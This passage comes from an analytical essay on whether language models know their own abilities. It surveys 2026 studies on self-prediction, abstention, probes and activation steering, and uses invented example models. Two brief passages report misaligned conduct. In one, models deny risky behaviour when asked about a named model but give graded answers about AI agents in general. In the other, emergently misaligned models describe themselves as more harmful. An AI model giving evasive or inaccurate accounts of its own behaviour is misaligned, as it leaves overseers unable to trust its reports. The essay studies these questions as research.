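| Internal signal of success | A probe's accuracy, then the effect of altering the signal | Shuffle labels within each subject; try another model's activations | The other model's activations predict success equally well, or the network makes no use of the signal |
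| Self-prediction with privileged access | Forecasts of the model's own outputs | An outside predictor with the same information, ideally a near-twin | The outsider does just as well |
| Second-order knowledge of one's own processing | Reports of what is happening inside the network | Compare internal interventions with unusual prompts | The model gives the same report in both cases |

Asking a model about AI models in general shows whether its estimate depends on who is attempting the task. It can also reveal information that the model leaves out when asked about itself. On a benchmark of risky behaviour, Blandfort and Pawar found that models denied everything when asked about a named model, even one other than themselves, but gave graded answers about AI agents in general.

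An outside predictor can be very simple. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) compares models with a rule based only on the model's average behaviour. If a model's answers change after 5% of edits to a prompt, for example, the rule always predicts "no change" and is right 95% of the time. A model's skill is the amount by which it beats this rule. The paper scores each numerical estimate as 1 minus the squared error. Reporter scores 0.91 and a rule that always predicts 50% scores 0.75, so Reporter's skill is +0.16. Chooser and Carrier score 0.66, for a skill of −0.09. Beating the rule does not show that a model knows anything specific to itself. Showing that requires comparison with a stronger outside predictor.

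Tasks on which models differ provide a stricter test. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering a problem, whether to solve it themselves or pass it to a stronger system. They then tested two of these models and an unrelated model, OLMoE, on the same 722 programming problems. After controlling for OLMoE's success, each model's decisions correlated with its own success at 0.22 to 0.32. After controlling for the model's own success, its decisions correlated with OLMoE's success at only 0.04 to 0.09. This is some evidence that the decisions reflect more than general difficulty. But OLMoE is a small model, and its failures may be a poor guide to which problems the deciding models find hard. A comparison with an unrelated model of similar strength to them would be more convincing.

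Varying the stakes shows whether a model is more cautious when it has more to lose. If failure cost $19, a contract would be worth accepting only if the chance of success were above 95%. Chooser succeeds on 90% of the contracts it accepts, so if it kept accepting the same ones, it would lose $50 (45 − 5 × 19) and do worse than if it declined everything.

Real refusals are hard to judge if nobody specifies the stakes. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions. It got 63.7% right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on the rest. If a right answer earned a dollar, a wrong answer lost a dollar and abstaining earned nothing, the model would have averaged about 27 cents per question when it had to answer and 17 cents when it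 could abstain. Abstaining this often would have earned more only if each wrong answer lost more than about $1.47. The prompt told the model to be very careful but didn't specify a penalty for wrong answers, so we can't say whether it abstained too much.

In another part of the experiment, the researchers told models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, although Gemma 3 27B hardly responded to the changes until the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and chose the one that worked best. The researchers gave the models the threshold, whereas a test with varied payoffs would require the models to work it out.

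Limiting a model's reasoning keeps a test of whether it knows what it can do from becoming a test of whether it can recognise a good answer. These two abilities can depend on different processes. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) had models state their confidence in answers they had already given. Altering Gemma 3 27B's activations just after the answer changed its stated confidence, but altering them just before the answer did not. Its confidence apparently came from evaluating the finished answer. Yang and colleagues let their models write a short rationale before deciding whether to pass on a problem, which might have let them start solving it. But models that gave their decision first did about as well, so the decisions probably did not depend on the written reasoning.

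### Changing an ability

The accounts differ most clearly about a model whose abilities have changed. Suppose researchers take a model that solves 90% of arithmetic problems and 90% of history questions, and fine-tune it on data that never mention its abilities until it solves only 30% of the arithmetic problems. They give a second copy the same amount of harmless training. Before and after training, they record each copy's estimates, the contracts it accepts at even stakes, and a success probe's predictions from its activations. Any fine-tuning can shift activations and spoil a probe, so they need to check that the probe still works on history questions and on the second copy.

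If the damaged model's estimates, choices and internal signal all fall for arithmetic but not for history, that is good evidence that it has a belief about its own ability. If only the choices change, it has a disposition that its statements don't reflect, like Chooser. If only the signal changes, the model resembles Carrier. If nothing changes, its earlier estimates probably came from an old description of itself or from how difficult the tasks looked. The researchers could then restore its arithmetic and see whether the same measures recover.

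In Yang and colleagues' study, training models to assess themselves sometimes damaged their ability to solve problems. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to output only "self-solve" or "delegate" for science questions left it with about 21% of its original performance. As its ability declined, its decisions increasingly matched what it could do before the training. This resembles the earlier example of a network whose answer about its arithmetic goes out of date.

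Reinforcement learning made the models' decisions match their current abilities much better, but left those abilities almost unchanged. Across eight comparisons, an average of 4.5% of problems moved between "can solve" and "can't solve", less than the 5.4% the researchers would expect from measuring the same model twice. The result shows that a model can learn to assess itself without losing its abilities, but not that its decisions would have changed to match if its abilities had changed.

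*Anosognosia in LLMs* (Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata, 2026) takes its title from the medical term for being unaware of one's own impairment. The researchers damaged networks by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, and asked four models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and how many bits their weights used. The answers did not reliably match the models' actual condition, even when the models could see text they had produced in that condition. Yet a probe could tell the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions apart almost perfectly from the activations after the first quantized layer.

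This is a gap between statements and internal states, but not quite a gap in the network's knowledge of its abilities. The probe identified which version of the network was running, not what that version could do, and the questions were about the weights. A man with a damaged nerve may know that he can't lift his arm without knowing which nerve is damaged. To test for the equivalent knowledge in a network, researchers would have to ask the quantized models about their chances of succeeding at particular tasks and let them decline some.

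There is more positive evidence about tendencies. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that models described themselves as more harmful after training that made them so, and as less harmful after further training reversed it. Binder and colleagues' models also predicted their changed behaviour better than their old behaviour. Neither experiment was about whether a model could succeed at a task. Nobody appears to have both raised and lowered an ability and measured the model's statements, choices and an internal signal together.

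### Altering the internal signal

A complementary experiment changes the signal that tracks a network's chances of success and leaves the ability alone. If the network's statements and choices both depend on this signal, lowering it should make the network give lower estimates and decline more tasks. If the network declines more tasks but its estimates don't change, the signal guides its behaviour without informing its reports. Researchers should also measure success rates, which would stay the same if the signal only monitors the ability.

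Ferrando and colleagues did something similar with the name features in Gemma 2 2B, and found a large effect on the model's refusals but only a small one on its statements.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues altered a broader signal in Gemma 3 27B. They took the difference between its activations on questions where it strongly favoured one answer and on questions where it was closer to abstaining, then added this difference to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions at the strongest low-confidence setting and 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence setting. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, although it answered nearly three times as many.

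They conclude that confidence drives the decision to abstain, and estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifting confidence from the abstention option to the other answers. But "confidence" here means the probability the model gives to each option, including abstaining, so a change that makes abstaining less probable will also make the model abstain less. The direction they altered may therefore encode a general readiness to answer as well as an estimate of being right. Testing the model at several levels of stakes could help separate the two.

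Another experiment suggests that such readiness also affects the confidence models state. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) had models answer a question, state their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted that decision better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but correctness with only 0.66. Steering the model along a direction specific to stated confidence changed its decisions.

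So a model's statements and choices may agree because both reflect how ready it is to stand by an answer, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is right. A close fit between estimates and decisions, such as Barkan and colleagues found, is therefore weaker evidence that a model reports its chances of success reliably. If researchers altered a signal and the model's statements and choices changed together, they would still have to check that the signal tracks success.

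Negative results also need careful interpretation. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of steering along directions connected with success, and none consistently changed how often the model succeeded. We should expect this if the signal only monitors success and doesn't affect it. A probe may also find a direction that predicts success but has little influence on the output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that restricting probes to more influential directions made steering much more effective, while the probes still detected concepts nearly as well. So even if altering one probe's direction has no effect, the network may still use the same information in another form.

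Most of these experiments concern answers that a model has already given or can produce in one step. A signal that predicts success on a long task, such as repairing a program, is a harder case. Researchers have not yet shown whether altering such a signal before the model starts the task would change both its estimate of its chances and its decision to take the task on.

### Does it matter what we call it?

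One could reply that this overcomplicates a simple question. A user about to give a model a task needs an accurate forecast, whether it comes from a belief, a disposition or a probe. Zeng and colleagues measure what they call self-modelling this way. A model succeeds whenever its reports match its behaviour, whether it relies on internal access, cues in the prompt or general knowledge of language models. They found that reinforcement learning improved these reports in three model families. They found no consistent advantage for models predicting themselves over models predicting each other, but on this view that doesn't count against the reports.

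The invented models seem to support this. Someone with the right equipment could earn $40 from any of them, by accepting only the contracts that Reporter rates at 90%, by letting Chooser decide, or by reading Carrier's probe. A real system can be useful in the same way, without anyone having to decide whether it believes anything. Yang and colleagues' trained version of Qwen3-4B gave a much larger model the mathematics problems it predicted it would fail. Together they got 80% right, compared with 69% for the small model alone and 72% when it passed on the same number of problems at random.

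But someone who cares only about predictive accuracy still has to decide whether to score statements, choices or activations, and that decision involves a view about where to look for the knowledge. Judged by their statements, Chooser and Carrier do worse than a rule that always predicts 50%, even though Chooser makes excellent choices and Carrier contains a signal as accurate as Reporter's estimates.

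The account also affects which failures count as failures of knowledge, and so how to fix them. Reporter loses money on half of its contracts, but its estimates of its abilities are already good, so more information about them would not help much. It needs to base its choices on those estimates. Chooser needs better estimates and no change to its choices. If a developer trained Chooser to accept everything it rates at 80%, its statements and choices would agree, but its profit would fall from $40 to nothing.

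The account matters most because it helps predict which successes will carry over to new conditions. After finding that models could not report their quantization, Izawa and colleagues trained one to do so from its internal states. It learned to identify the versions used in training, but failed when the researchers used a different method of quantization. Its accuracy on familiar versions could not have revealed that it had learned to match particular internal patterns to labels, rather than to recognise quantization in general.

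Training transferred better between subjects in Yang and colleagues' experiments. Models trained only on mathematics or science also became better at judging which programming problems they could solve. After training on mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.36 to 0.64 on a measure that averages performance on the problems a model can and can't solve, where 1 is perfect. Qwen3-4B trained on mathematics did less well on science, scoring 0.51. These models seem to have learned something more general than a list of topics they are good at, though their judgement doesn't seem equally good in every subject.

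It is fair to say that failing on a new kind of quantization is just another failure of accuracy, and that researchers should test on more kinds of task. When a model will do the same sort of work under the same conditions as in the test, its record is all a user needs. But nobody can test every future task, or repeat every test whenever a developer retrains the model, so users need some idea of what produced a good score to decide how far to trust it. A model that relies on a stored description should become unreliable when its abilities change, and one that judges by apparent difficulty should be wrong about tasks like the websocket task.

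Some of the philosophical disagreements make no such difference. Once we know how Chooser would choose, plan and speak across a wide range of situations, calling its disposition a belief does not change what we should expect it to do. Ryleans and intellectualists could agree on every score in the table of invented models and still disagree about whether know-how is knowledge of a fact.
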